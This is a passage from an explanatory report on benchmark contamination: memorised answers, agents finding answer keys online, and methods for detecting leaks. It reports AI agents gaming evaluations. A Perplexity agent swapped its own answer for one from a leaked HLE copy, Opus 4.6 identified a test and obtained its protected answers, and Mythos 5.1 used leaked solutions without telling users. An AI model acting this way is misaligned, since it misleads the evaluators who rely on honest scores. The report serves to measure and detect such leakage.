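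The new benchmark also differs from BrowseComp in ways other than date. Many of its questions are about software vulnerabilities and other database records, and search engines may not index such new pages as well as old ones. Some of the BrowseComp scores may also come from a different test setup. *LiveBrowseComp* describes a single setup for all models, but its BrowseComp and BrowseComp-ZH scores for DeepSeek v3.2 are identical to those the model's developer published.

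A separate group of annotators tested how hard the questions were for people. They had to spend at least two hours on a question before giving up, and they solved 30% of the BrowseComp questions they tried and 31% of the LiveBrowseComp ones. This is good evidence that the new questions are not much harder for people, but weaker evidence about agents, because people and agents don't always struggle with the same questions, as the *K-BrowseComp* results showed.

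### Leaks, knowledge and guesses

A correct closed-book answer can come from a leaked question, from broad knowledge or from a guess. *LiveBrowseComp* acknowledges that answering correctly without tools does not prove memorisation. Its results make blind guessing an unlikely explanation for correct closed-book answers on BrowseComp, since answering without tools scored less than 2% on the new questions. But they don't show whether those BrowseComp answers came from leaked questions, broad knowledge or guesses that draw on knowledge.

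MiniMax M2.5 answered about twice as many BrowseComp questions without tools as any of the larger models, even though larger models usually remember more facts. It has 230 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted in training), while DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion. BrowseComp questions or close copies in MiniMax's training data would explain the result, but so might training on similar subjects or a greater willingness to guess.

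A better experiment would use three sets of questions, written to the same rules and on the same subjects:

- BrowseComp's published questions.
- New, unpublished questions about equally old and obscure facts.
- New, unpublished questions about facts that appeared after the models' training.

Suppose a model without tools scored 40% on the published questions, 30% on new questions about old facts and 2% on new questions about recent facts. The 10-point gap between the first two sets would be the effect of leaks, the 28-point gap between the last two would come from knowledge, and the remaining 2 points would be guesses. Testing an agent with search on the two new sets would also show how much knowledge helps when it can search, as long as search engines cover the old and new pages equally well.

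A simpler control is to test only models whose training data ended before the tasks were published, as *TML-Bench* (2026) did for its data science tasks. A model trained before BrowseComp's release in 2025 can't have seen its questions, so any closed-book success must come from knowledge or guessing. This control is harder to use with BrowseComp, however, because its writers kept only questions that some of those older models failed.

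Asking a model to recite the test can provide direct evidence of a leak. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes how GPT-5 questioned other models about a programming benchmark for up to 15 turns per task. Given little more than a task's identifier, Gemini 3 Flash reproduced details of the task description and the exact fix, which general knowledge of programming can't explain. A similar test for BrowseComp would give a model half of a question and ask for the other half. A model that failed this test might still have learned the answer from a paraphrase. Statistical tests for training contamination also have limits.

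### Results from newer models

The top BrowseComp score on Steel.dev's leaderboard is now 92.2%, so the share of correct answers that comes from memory matters more than it used to. Pang, Su and colleagues (2026) found in *Glasseek* that GPT-5.5 could answer up to 28% of BrowseComp in a single turn without retrieval. If it remembered 28% of the answers, its reported score of 84.4% with search implies it found about 78% of the rest.

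Pang and colleagues call benchmark answers memorised in training "internal leakage", but attribute GPT-5.5's result to models' increasingly broad knowledge. Their test can't distinguish between these explanations. They also tested smaller open models based on Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, which answered only 1.5% of the questions on average, although these models appeared after BrowseComp's release. Evidently, a model trained after a benchmark went online can't always recite its answers.

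*EvoBrowseComp* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is a second test that uses recent facts. Language models wrote its 400 English and 400 Chinese questions, and each answer has to depend on information from 2026. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 46.2% on the English questions with tools and 9.0% without. A Qwen3 model released in July 2025 scored 3.5% in English and 7.0% in Chinese without tools, although it can't have read the questions or any news from 2026. It must have guessed those answers or been asked some questions that didn't need recent facts, so a score of a few per cent without tools is not evidence of a leak.

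Three models scored 23 to 28 points lower on the English part of EvoBrowseComp than on BrowseComp, but this comparison has more problems than the one in *LiveBrowseComp*. People solved only 22% of the EvoBrowseComp questions within two hours, so that test may be harder. The BrowseComp scores came from the models' developers, while Wang and colleagues limited every agent to 40 tool calls. The limit greatly affected DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which exceeded it on 75.5% of the English questions and scored 16.5% at its highest reasoning effort, but scored 34.5% at a lower effort.

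Pang and colleagues provide a cleaner comparison because they ran several models on both BrowseComp and LiveBrowseComp in the same setup and blocked known copies of the benchmarks. GLM-5.2 fell from 66.0% on BrowseComp to 41.1% on LiveBrowseComp, Qwen3.6-27B from 52.0% to 29.3%, and their own small agent, Glasseeker-9B, from 61.6% to 31.3%. Mismatched setups therefore don't fully explain the drop of 23 to 30 points.

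Remembered answers can't easily explain Glasseeker-9B's lower score on LiveBrowseComp. The agent is built on a Qwen3.5 model with 9 billion parameters, and probably remembers no more of BrowseComp than the larger Qwen3.5 models that answered 1.5% of it. Without those answers, its score would drop by less than a point, but it dropped by 30. Its training may have suited BrowseComp's style of question, or LiveBrowseComp may be harder for agents in ways that the human annotators didn't notice. An agent can therefore score much lower on recent questions even if it remembers almost no answers to older ones.

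## Answers an agent finds online during the test

A model trained before a benchmark came out can't have memorised its answers, but an agent that uses the model can still find them online during the test. For example, the GAIA paper prints the question about the *H. pylori* and acne trial together with its answer, 90. An agent that searches for the question's wording may open the paper instead of the trial's registry entry, copy the number and be marked correct.

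Han, Mankikar and colleagues (2025) named this problem in *Search-Time Data Contamination*. They define it as an agent retrieving clues to an answer that come from the benchmark itself. A copy of the dataset counts, as does a blog post that discusses one of its questions. A report of the Netherlands' match against Argentina doesn't count, even though it contains the answer to SimpleQA's World Cup question, because the report would exist without SimpleQA.

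Clean training data doesn't stop an agent from finding answers online during the test, because people can post them after training has ended. If somebody uploads an answer key in May, any agent with search may score higher in June, even if its model hasn't changed. Investigators can check the agent's search log for the pages it opened, whereas a memorised answer leaves no such record.

### Benchmark copies on Hugging Face

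Han and colleagues at the data company Scale AI tested three of Perplexity's search agents on HLE, SimpleQA and GPQA in May and June 2025. GPQA is a set of 448 graduate-level science questions, and each agent answered them four times. A short program then marked a question as contaminated if the address of any page the agents had retrieved for it contained both "huggingface" and the benchmark's name, such as "hle" or "gpqa".

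| Benchmark | Sonar Pro | Sonar Reasoning Pro | Sonar Deep Research |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLE | 84 (3.4%) | 86 (3.4%) | 80 (3.4%) |
| SimpleQA | 52 (1.2%) | 48 (1.1%) | 43 (1.0%) |
| GPQA (runs, four per question) | 42 (2.3%) | 34 (1.9%) | 74 (4.2%) |

The rate was about 3% for HLE and 2.1% across all nine tests. The paper's abstract mistakenly gives the HLE rate as the rate for the three benchmarks together.

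In one HLE example, Sonar Deep Research worked out its own answer, then found a copy of the dataset that gave a different answer. It compared the two and submitted the one from the dataset. Its own answer was wrong, so it scored the point only because it had found the copy.

HLE's organisers restrict access to the dataset on Hugging Face, but other users had uploaded unrestricted copies.

The program checks only a page's address, so it also counts copies that never showed the agent the relevant answer. It could also count an unrelated dataset, because the letters "hle" occur in words like "athlete" and "Ashley". It misses every copy outside Hugging Face, and any copy there whose address doesn't include the benchmark's name.

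Han and colleagues also tried agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, which almost never retrieved a Hugging Face link. The researchers suspect that those companies' search tools can't read the site's dataset previews. If so, two equally capable models can have very different leak rates just because they use different search tools.

### The effect on the score

On HLE, Sonar Pro was over 10 points more accurate on contaminated questions than on the others, and Sonar Deep Research was about 20 points more accurate. These gaps don't prove that finding copies online helped, because the contaminated questions may have been easier to begin with.

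The researchers therefore reran the contaminated questions with Hugging Face blocked, and accuracy fell by about 15 points. The questions were the same, so a difference in difficulty can't explain the fall. The figure is rough because each agent had only about 80 contaminated HLE questions. The abstract of the later workshop version of *Search-Time Data Contamination* mentions the fall but doesn't give a number.

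Online copies of GPQA questions helped Sonar Deep Research, but only the second test showed this. When the researchers blocked Hugging Face, the agent's accuracy on the contaminated questions dropped. The first test missed the effect because, without the copies, those questions were harder than average for the agent. Even with the copies available, the agents did no better on the contaminated questions than on the rest, and sometimes did worse.

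For HLE as a whole, a gain of 15 points on 3.4% of the questions comes to:

0.034 × 15 ≈ 0.5 points

That is about 13 of the 2,500 questions. The effect on SimpleQA was even smaller. Sonar Pro answered all 52 contaminated questions correctly, but it was only about seven points less accurate on the others. The copies therefore can't have added much more than a tenth of a point to its score.

On HLE, an agent that would otherwise get 20% of the contaminated questions right could gain up to 2.7 points by copying every answer. The agents gained far less, which suggests that they often retrieved a copy without seeing or using the answer in it.

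Half a point can still change a ranking. Suppose one agent would score 40.3% on HLE without the copies and another would score 40.0%. If only the second agent's search tool returns the copies, that agent will score 40.5% and move ahead. Real gaps can be this small. Without tools, Grok 4 scored 25.4% on HLE and GPT-5 25.3%.

Even without leaks, a gap of half a point would be weak evidence about which agent is better, because chance alone moves a score of 40% on HLE by about one point in either direction. Repeating the test many times would reduce the effect of chance but not the effect of leaks, which always favour the agent that finds them.

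### Searching with part of the web switched off

Perplexity lets its customers filter search results by site and by date. Han and colleagues used these filters to find out how much the agents depended on different parts of the web. Besides normal search and the run with Hugging Face blocked, they tested three conditions:

- **No search.** The agent can't retrieve anything, so it has to rely on what its model knows and can work out. The difference from the normal score is the total contribution of search, honest or not.
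- **Hugging Face only.** The agent can search that site and nothing else. If the copies were enough to answer most questions, scores would be high here.
- **Date cutoff.** The agent can only retrieve pages published at least a day before the benchmark's release. This should exclude copies and discussions of the benchmark, because they can't be older than the benchmark itself.

With normal search, Sonar Deep Research scored about three times as high on HLE as it did without search, and more than twice as high on SimpleQA. Scores on GPQA hardly changed in any condition. The models could already answer most of its questions without the web.

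Blocking Hugging Face lowered the HLE and SimpleQA scores only slightly, and agents restricted to Hugging Face did far worse than agents that could search the older web. Most of the benefit of search therefore came from other sites.

The date cutoff is harder to interpret. It lowered scores on HLE and SimpleQA, most visibly for Sonar Deep Research on HLE, so pages published after the benchmarks' release must have been useful. Some of the pages it removed may have been copies of the questions on sites other than Hugging Face, while others may have been new research papers or better reference articles, which an honest researcher would also use.

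The filter is also imperfect because it relies on the dates that websites supply. Perplexity warned the researchers that the filter may mishandle undated pages. A page with an old date can also contain new text, for example if somebody adds a benchmark question to an old forum thread. We therefore can't tell from the test how much of the drop was due to leaks.

### Medical questions and three kinds of leakage

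Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, examined the contents of retrieved pages as well as their addresses. They distinguish three kinds of leakage:

- **Benchmark metadata leakage** means that the search results include an address connected with the benchmark or with sites that often host test questions. The agent may not have opened the page yet. The detector looks for a list of sites and keywords in the addresses.
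- **Question-context leakage** means that a retrieved page contains the question's wording, or the passage behind the question, but not the reference answer. The detector finds the longest stretch of text that the page shares with the question and divides its length by the length of the question.
- **Explicit answer leakage** means that a page contains both the question and its reference answer. An LLM judge reads the page and decides.

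The first detector searches for very broad keywords, including "quiz", "question" and "test", so an ordinary medical page about blood tests could trigger it, as could a web address containing the word "latest". This may be why it flagged 48% of the HLE questions in the study, although only 2% had an explicit leak.

The third detector is much stricter. It counts a leak only when the judge finds a long passage copied word for word from the question, with the right answer attached. A similar practice question about a patient of a different age doesn't count. When people checked the judge's decisions on two benchmarks, about 95% of its detections on MedQA were correct. On 160 questions from Medbullets, it raised no false alarms but missed about one leak in six, so the counts are probably somewhat low.

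The main experiment used Tongyi Deep Research, an openly available agent with complete search logs, on 6,803 questions from six medical benchmarks. Medical exam questions are an extreme case, because students share them on revision sites, flashcard services and forums. The rates below therefore don't carry over to a benchmark like BrowseComp.

| Benchmark | Questions | Questions with an explicit leak |
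|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 1,273 | 34 (2.7%) |
| MMLU, medical subjects | 544 | 42 (7.7%) |
| MedMCQA | 2,089 | 507 (24.3%) |
| MedXpertQA | 2,450 | 23 (0.9%) |
| HLE, biology and chemistry | 149 | 3 (2.0%) |
| Medbullets | 298 | 9 (3.0%) |

Nearly a quarter of the MedMCQA questions leaked. Wang and colleagues suggest that older benchmarks leak more because websites have had longer to copy them. Age can't be the whole explanation, however, because MedQA is older than MedMCQA and leaked far less. The agent also took about 16 turns per question on MedMCQA, compared with fewer than 7 on MedQA, which gave it more chances to find a leak. (A turn is one round of reasoning, searching or opening a page, and reading the result.)

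MedMCQA's questions come from entrance exams for postgraduate medical training in India. Some of the revision pages may therefore be older than the benchmark and have copied their questions from the same exams. Under Han and colleagues' definition, such a page isn't contamination, because it doesn't come from the benchmark. Wang and colleagues also count pages that closely overlap with the benchmark. An agent can find the answer on a page whether or not the page came from the benchmark, but a date cutoff wouldn't remove pages older than the benchmark.

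### Before and after the agent sees the answer

Wang and colleagues compared the agent's answer at the turn when an explicit leak occurred with its answer one turn later:

| Benchmark | Explicit leaks (turns) | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 39 | 7.7% | 89.7% |
| MMLU, medical subjects | 56 | 17.9% | 82.1% |
| MedMCQA | 769 | 19.3% | 79.5% |
| MedXpertQA | 25 | 8.0% | 48.0% |
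| HLE, biology and chemistry | 5 | 20.0% | 100.0% |
| Medbullets | 10 | 0.0% | 80.0% |

These jumps exaggerate the effect of the leaks. The researchers counted a turn as wrong if the agent hadn't yet given an answer, so many of the "before" cases may be questions that the agent was still working on and would have answered correctly later. With search switched off, the same agent got 89% of all MedQA questions right, so it probably could have solved more than 8% of the leaked ones by itself.

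The agent didn't always answer correctly as soon as it found a leaked answer. Some websites list the options of a multiple-choice question in a different order, which can lead the agent to choose the wrong letter at first, though it may correct the mistake a turn or two later. On Medbullets, it eventually got eight of the nine leaked questions right.

The researchers also used a Cox model, a statistical method that medical researchers use to study how long patients survive. Here it estimates how quickly the agent reaches a correct answer:

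h(t) = h₀(t) × exp(β₁x₁(t) + β₂x₂(t) + β₃x₃(t))

In this formula, h(t) is the rate at which agents reach a correct answer at turn *t*, among those that haven't reached one yet. The baseline rate, without any leaks, is h₀(t). Each *x* stands for one kind of leakage and changes from 0 to 1 once it has occurred. The rate is then multiplied by exp(β), the hazard ratio.

For explicit leaks, the hazard ratio ranged from 2.2 on Medbullets to 8.9 on HLE, though the HLE estimate comes from only three leaked questions and has a 95% confidence interval of 2.5 to 32. On MedMCQA the ratio was 2.27, so an agent that had seen the answer was a little over twice as likely to become correct at the next opportunity as one that hadn't.

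Metadata leakage had a hazard ratio below 1 on five of the six benchmarks, which would mean that the agent took longer to reach a correct answer after seeing a suspicious address. The delay probably came from the difficulty of the questions rather than from the addresses, since an agent struggling with a hard question runs more searches and so sees more suspicious addresses.

### Where the "up to 4%" comes from

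The abstract reports that search-time contamination can inflate performance "by up to 4%", and the introduction links this figure to the HLE questions. The figure appears to be the difference between the agent's score on all 149 questions (24.83%) and its score on the questions without metadata leakage (20.78%).

These scores are for different sets of questions. The first is 37 out of 149. The second is 16 out of 77, which leaves out the 72 questions that had a suspicious address somewhere in their search results. The agent got 21 of those 72 right. For 66 of the 72, the study found neither the question's wording nor its answer on any page the agent opened. The agent got 18 of those 66 right, and there is no evidence that a leak helped with any of them. The 72 questions may have been easier, or the difference may be due to chance, which is quite likely with so few questions.

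Only three questions had an explicit leak, and the agent got all three right. If it had got all three wrong without the leaks, its score would have been 34 out of 149, or 22.8%. The leaks the study detected therefore raised its score by at most about two percentage points.

The same subtraction gives strange results for the other benchmarks. The table compares it with two other calculations from the study's figures. The first, the upper limit, assumes that the agent would have failed every question with an explicit leak. The second assumes that those questions were as hard as the rest.

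| Benchmark | Overall score minus score without metadata leakage (points) | Most that explicit leaks could have added (points) | Estimate if leaked questions were as hard as the rest (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | −1.5 | 2.6 | 0.2 |
| MMLU, medical subjects | +0.6 | 7.5 | 0.2 |
| MedMCQA | −2.9 | 23.0 | 2.4 |
| MedXpertQA | +3.0 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| HLE, biology and chemistry | +4.1 | 2.0 | 1.5 |
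| Medbullets | +1.8 | 2.7 | 0.4 |

According to the subtraction method, leaks lowered the agent's score on MedMCQA, the benchmark with by far the most leaked answers. The same method shows leaks adding three points on MedXpertQA, where too few answers leaked to raise the score by even one point.

Leaks probably raised the score most on MedMCQA, where they affected a quarter of the questions. The upper limit of 23 points is unrealistic because the agent didn't need most of the leaks; it answered 72% of the benchmark's questions correctly without any search. If it would also have answered 72% of the leaked questions correctly without the leaks, they added about five points. If it would have done as well on them as it did on the other questions with search, they added 2.4 points.

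### Gemini and two other commercial agents

Wang and colleagues also tested three commercial agents on the first 100 MedQA questions. These agents don't provide their full search logs, so the researchers looked for each question's text on the pages the agent had visited, then checked by hand whether the answer was there too.

| Agent | Questions with a leaked answer | Score without search | Score with search |
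|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Deep Research | 60% | 97% | 99% |
| Step Deep Research | 9% | 92% | 93% |
| Valyu Deep Research | 0% | not tested | 87% |

Gemini Deep Research visited a page with the question and its answer for 60 of the 100 questions. Yet search raised its score by only two points, because it already got 97% right without search. The same leak rate would inflate scores far more on a hard test, where an agent that could solve only a quarter of the questions by itself might gain as much as 45 points.

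Tongyi Deep Research's rate on all of MedQA was 2.7%, but this isn't directly comparable with Gemini's rate. For Tongyi, the judge read the content the agent retrieved at each turn, whereas for Gemini the researchers checked the pages on its list of visited addresses. Gemini may also open more pages per question. It is hard to say how much of the gap comes from the agents themselves.

The 60% is also compatible with Han and colleagues' finding that Gemini almost never retrieved a Hugging Face link. Medical exam questions are on many other sites, so an agent can find the answers without using Hugging Face. The two teams also tested different versions of Gemini, about a year apart.

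### Finding the article behind a question

Valyu's rate of zero is probably due to where it searches. Wang and colleagues believe it relies on selected sources such as PubMed, a database of biomedical research, instead of the open web. To test this, they gave it 100 questions from PubMedQA, a benchmark built from PubMed abstracts. The appendix reports contamination for 65 of the 100 questions, but the main text gives a rate of 78%. The paper doesn't explain the difference.

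Each PubMedQA question asks something that a particular study investigated, and the reference answer is yes, no or maybe. Models usually receive the study's abstract, from which PubMedQA removes the conclusion. An agent that finds the published article therefore gets roughly the same material, with some extra help from the conclusion.

Wang and colleagues treat this as contamination, but in a test of search it looks more like research. One way to decide is to check whether the same method would work on a question that isn't in any benchmark. If a doctor asks whether a treatment reduces pain after surgery, an agent that is good at finding the relevant study can help. Skill at finding answer keys wouldn't help, because nobody has posted one for the doctor's question. GAIA's *H. pylori* question works like PubMedQA's, since the whole task is to find the trial's registry entry.

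If a test is meant to measure whether a model can interpret a study's results, an agent that reads the study's conclusion online has skipped the task. The simplest remedy is to turn off search and supply the abstract without its conclusion, as PubMedQA normally does.

Even as a search test, PubMedQA is easier than real use, because a question written from an article tends to share its wording. Searching for the question can therefore bring the article to the top of the results. A doctor who has never seen the article will probably use different words, so the score may overstate how well the agent finds studies for real users, even though the agent hasn't cheated. *LakeQA*'s annotators avoided this problem by rewording their questions so they didn't match the names of the source files.

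A page that lists PubMedQA's questions with their yes, no or maybe labels would be an explicit leak under any definition. Wang and colleagues don't report how many of the 65 cases involved such a page and how many involved only the original article, so this figure isn't evidence that Valyu copied answers.

### Anthropic's corrected BrowseComp scores

On 6 March 2026, Anthropic lowered the BrowseComp scores of Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 after an improved check found more leaked answers, according to the changelog in each model's *System Card* (Anthropic, 2026). A system card is a developer's report on a new model's abilities and safety. Anthropic had tested each model both as a single agent and as a team of agents that divide up the work.

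| Model | Setup | Answers flagged | Correction | Old score | New score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | Team | 11 | Re-run without the leaks, 8 still correct | 86.81% | 86.57% |
| Opus 4.6 | Single agent | 3 | All marked wrong | 83.97% | 83.73% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | Team | 11 | Re-run without the leaks, 5 still correct | 82.62% | 82.07% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | Single agent | 9 | All marked wrong | 74.72% | 74.01% |

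In two cases, Opus 4.6 identified the test and obtained its protected answers, behaviour that the OECD's AI incident monitor classifies as a hazard.

Each of BrowseComp's 1,266 questions is worth about 0.08 points, so the corrections are small. Three lost answers account exactly for the drop in Opus 4.6's team score. Sonnet 4.6's team score fell by the equivalent of seven answers, although, judging by the changelog, it lost only six. Anthropic doesn't explain the difference.

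Running the flagged questions again is fairer than marking them wrong. If Anthropic had marked all 11 of the Opus team's flagged answers wrong, the score would have dropped by 0.87 points instead of 0.24, and the agents would have lost credit for eight questions they could solve without a leaked answer. The two single-agent scores are probably slightly too low for this reason. But a re-run costs more, and the tester must find and block every page that leaks the answer.

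In the re-runs without the leaks, the teams solved 13 of the 22 flagged questions (59%) across the two models, compared with more than 80% of BrowseComp as a whole. This suggests that agents find leaked answers more often on questions that are hard for them, perhaps because they search longer, although the sample is small and may include some questions twice. If the same is true of the medical benchmarks, the estimates above that treat leaked questions as no harder than the rest are too low.

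Anthropic made a similar correction to Opus 4.6's score on HLE with tools, which fell from 53.1% to 53.0% after the improved check found three more attempts that used leaked answers. The company blocks sites known to discuss the benchmark. Another Claude model reads the record of every attempt and flags any that may have used a leaked answer. People review the flagged attempts and mark the confirmed cases wrong.

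The three HLE cases and the 12 single-agent BrowseComp cases are only those that the original check missed. Anthropic doesn't say how many that check had already caught, so these counts don't show how often the models found leaked answers in total. Even after the corrections, Anthropic's scores aren't directly comparable with those of other developers. The improved check alone lowered Sonnet 4.6's single-agent score by about 0.7 points, so a company that removes leaked answers can fall at least that far behind a competitor that doesn't look for them.

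### Later system cards

Anthropic's later system cards give less information about leaks in BrowseComp. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, published in June, reports BrowseComp scores for Mythos 5 of 88.0% as a single agent and 93.3% as a team. The sections on those results don't mention a check for leaked answers or give a number of flagged cases, so a reader can't tell whether there were too few to mention or Anthropic left them out. At 93.3%, the team failed only about 85 questions, so 11 leaked answers would be substantial by comparison.

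By September, BrowseComp was no longer among the search tests in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The card still included HLE, again with blocked sites and a model that reviewed every attempt. Anthropic marked confirmed cases of leaked answers as wrong but didn't report how many there were, so nobody outside the company can calculate how much the leaks would have changed the score.

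The September card also includes a test of what models do when they find a solution by accident. Anthropic gave them coding tasks in which the answer was already in the files, for example in a newer version of the same software. Mythos 5.1 used the leaked answer without telling the user 70.1% of the time. The rate may be different on a benchmark like BrowseComp, which tests web search rather than coding, and nobody had told the models that they couldn't read the files. But a tester who reads only an agent's final answers will probably miss many leaks.

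## What contamination checks can and cannot establish

An investigator who suspects that a benchmark has leaked can try to establish three claims:

- Exposure: the question and its answer, or a close copy, were in the model's training data or on a page that the agent retrieved.
- Use: the model relied on this material when it answered.
- Inflation: the material raised the score by a particular amount.

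An agent can retrieve a copy of a dataset without reading the relevant row, so proof of exposure doesn't establish that the agent used the answer. Even if it did copy the answer, its score may not be inflated, because it might have found the answer anyway, as the re-runs of Claude's flagged BrowseComp answers suggest.

Occasionally a single case supports all three. When Perplexity's agent found a copy of HLE and swapped its own wrong answer for the posted one, its log showed the exposure, its written reasoning showed the use, and the inflation was one question. Most checks establish much less:

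| Check | What the investigator needs | Claim it can support |
|---|---|---|
| Text overlap with training data | The training data | Exposure |
| Membership test | The probabilities that the model assigns to words | Exposure, weakly |
| Order-permutation test | Those probabilities, and a dataset in arbitrary order | Exposure |
| Parallel test | New questions of equal difficulty | Inflation, from any cause |
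| Inspection of search logs | The logs | Exposure, sometimes use |
| Re-run with the leak blocked | Control over the agent's search tool | Use and inflation |

### Text overlap

Developers can search their own training data for a benchmark's wording. Most look for shared n-grams, which are runs of *n* consecutive words. Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024), in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, define the overlap of a text of *m* words as:

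overlap = (number of its n-grams that also occur in the training data) / (m − n + 1)

A 20-word question contains 14 runs of seven consecutive words. If seven of those runs appear in the training data, the overlap is 50%. Some developers use a simpler rule. *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples* (Yang, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) reports that OpenAI counted a shared run of 13 words as contamination for GPT-3 and a shared string of 50 characters for GPT-4.

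A match proves that the string was in the data, but not that the answer was next to it. A match can also be a coincidence. Yang and colleagues show two different algebra questions that have the same four answer options ("True, True", "False, False" and so on), which is enough to trigger a match. Ordinary prose also overlaps a lot. Duan and colleagues checked Wikipedia articles held out of the training portion of the Pile, a public training dataset. On average, 32.5% of the articles' seven-word sequences still occurred in the training portion. A question that contains a phrase from Wikipedia, as many SimpleQA questions presumably do, could therefore look contaminated even if no copy of the benchmark was in the data.

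The more serious problem is that overlap checks can miss reworded questions. One question in GSM8K, a benchmark of school arithmetic problems, is about Janet, whose ducks lay 16 eggs a day. Yang and colleagues had the question reworded with the same numbers and answer. The longest phrases the two versions share, such as "muffins for her friends", are four words long, so a 13-word rule can't match them.

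Models can learn a lot from reworded copies of test questions. Yang and colleagues trained Llama 2 13B on a reworded version of MMLU, a multiple-choice test in 57 subjects, and its score rose from 54.8% to 85.9%. An overlap filter would have passed the reworded test as clean. The size of the gain isn't typical, because the model went through the reworded test 16 times in training, which no developer would do by accident.

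Their alternative first finds the training examples closest in meaning to each test question, then asks a strong language model whether any of them is a reworded copy. It found reworded versions of 12.8% of HumanEval, a programming test, in a training set that GPT-3.5 wrote. This method catches more copies, though it can still miss those that the first step doesn't retrieve. Reworded copies still appear in newer training data, such as Olmo 3's. Both methods require access to the training data, which few developers publish.

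### Membership tests

Outsiders can instead run a membership test, which tries to determine from a model's behaviour whether a particular text was in its training data. The best known is Min-K% Prob, which Shi, Ajith and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting Pretraining Data from Large Language Models*, introduced. A language model assigns a probability to each token, given the tokens before it. An unseen text is likely to contain a few tokens with very low probabilities, and a text from the training data should contain fewer. The test therefore ignores most of the text and averages the log probabilities of its least likely *k*% of tokens:

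Min-K%(x) = (1/E) × Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

The sum is over those least likely tokens, and *E* is how many there are. Shi and colleagues set *k* to 20, so for a sentence of ten tokens the score uses only two. If their probabilities are 0.10 and 0.05, the score is (−2.30 − 3.00) / 2 = −2.65. If a second sentence has probabilities of 0.002 and 0.001 instead, its score is (−6.21 − 6.91) / 2 = −6.56. With a threshold of −4, the test would flag only the first sentence as training data.

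*Pretraining Data Detection for Large Language Models* (2024) points out that Min-K% tends to flag unseen texts made of common words as training data, because none of their tokens has a low probability.

Researchers usually report the quality of such a test as its AUC, the chance that it gives a higher score to a randomly chosen training text than to a randomly chosen unseen text. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect test gives 1. Shi and colleagues reported an average AUC of 0.72 for Min-K% on WikiMIA, a set of Wikipedia articles about events. The training texts were 394 articles from before 2017, and the unseen texts were 394 articles from 2023 or later.

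That choice of articles was a flaw, because old and new articles also cover different events and use different names, whether or not a model has seen them. Duan and colleagues removed the difference in dates by taking both groups from the Pile, one from the portion used for training and the other from the portion held back. Min-K%'s AUC fell to 0.52 for the largest model they tested. None of the five membership tests exceeded 0.6, except on computer code. *LLM Dataset Inference* (2024) also independently concluded that Min-K% and similar tests distinguish texts by date rather than by whether a model has seen them.

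The tests perform poorly partly because developers train on enormous datasets and go through most of the text about once, so a single document leaves little trace. Seen and unseen texts also share many phrases, which makes them harder to tell apart. When Duan and colleagues changed a tiny fraction of the tokens in a training text, the tests confidently classified it as unseen, often more confidently than texts that really were unseen. A lightly edited benchmark question would probably go undetected too.

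A weak test is even less useful when few questions have leaked. Suppose 50 of a benchmark's 1,000 questions were in the training data, and a test flags 60% of those but also 40% of the rest. Its AUC would be about 0.6, which is better than most of Duan and colleagues' results. It would flag 30 leaked questions and 380 clean ones, so only about 7% of the flagged questions would have leaked.

### The order of the questions

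*Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models* (Oren, Meister and colleagues, 2023) uses the order of questions in a benchmark file as evidence of contamination. This order is usually arbitrary, so if a model assigns a noticeably higher probability to the published order than to shuffled versions of the same file, it has probably trained on that file.

The simplest version of the test compares the published order with many random shuffles:

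p = (1 + number of shuffles more probable than the published order) / (1 + number of shuffles)

If none of 99 shuffles is more probable than the published order, p is 1/100. A model that had never seen the file would produce a result this extreme about once in 100 tests. Smaller p-values would take a very large number of shuffles, so Oren and colleagues also split the file into about 50 pieces, shuffle each one separately, and test whether the published order is on average more probable than the shuffled ones.

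Researchers measured how much contamination the test could detect by training a 1.4-billion-parameter model on data containing ten test sets. For sets that appeared ten or more times, the second method gave p-values of 2 in 100 billion or less. For the three sets that appeared once, it gave 0.16, 0.46 and 0.48, which are consistent with chance. The test began to detect contamination at around four copies.

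A small p-value is strong evidence of contamination only if the order of the questions is arbitrary. If someone sorted them by topic or date, a model might assign the sorted file a higher probability without having seen it. Oren and colleagues suspected that at least 14 of MMLU's 57 files had a non-arbitrary order and left them out.

Running many tests can also produce low p-values by chance. In one study of five public models, the lowest of 38 p-values was 0.001, for Mistral-7B on a set of school science questions. If all the models were clean and the tests independent, at least one value that low would turn up about 4% of the time. The paper treats the result as borderline and doesn't claim that Mistral-7B was contaminated.

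For web benchmarks, the main weakness is that the test detects only copies of the file in its original order. The GAIA paper prints a handful of questions with their answers, and a blog post may discuss just one. Neither contains enough of the file for the test to detect its order. A tiny p-value means that the file was almost certainly in the training data, but it doesn't measure the effect on the score, which could be large or zero.

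### Newer models and reinforcement learning

Tests that rely on probabilities have become harder to apply, because many commercial models return only text. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Membership Inference with Simple N-Gram Coverage* (2025) offers a test that needs only a model's written output, and covers some models for which the usual membership scores can't be computed. It also warns that an updated WikiMIA probably has the same problem with dates as the original.

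Researchers still tend to test new methods on old open models because they need to know what was in the training data. *Gap-K%* (2026), for example, evaluates its new membership test on Pythia, Mamba and the first LLaMA models, all at least two years old. Results are modest even on models of that age. *Detecting Pretraining Data in Large Language Models from a Free-Energy Perspective* (2026) reports average AUCs for Min-K% of 0.56 to 0.62 on original texts, depending on their length, and 0.53 to 0.58 on paraphrases.

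Newer models also go through reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a model for correct answers instead of training it to reproduce a text. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* shows that reinforcement learning can hide earlier contamination. The researchers first trained a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters on worked answers to half the questions in each of six mathematics and science benchmarks, then checked whether ten tests could tell those questions from the other half. A simple test based on the average probability of the model's responses had an AUC of 0.75, which fell to 0.61 after a short round of reinforcement learning on clean questions. The best test's AUC fell from 0.89 to 0.80, but using that test requires knowing what the training data looked like, which outsiders rarely do.

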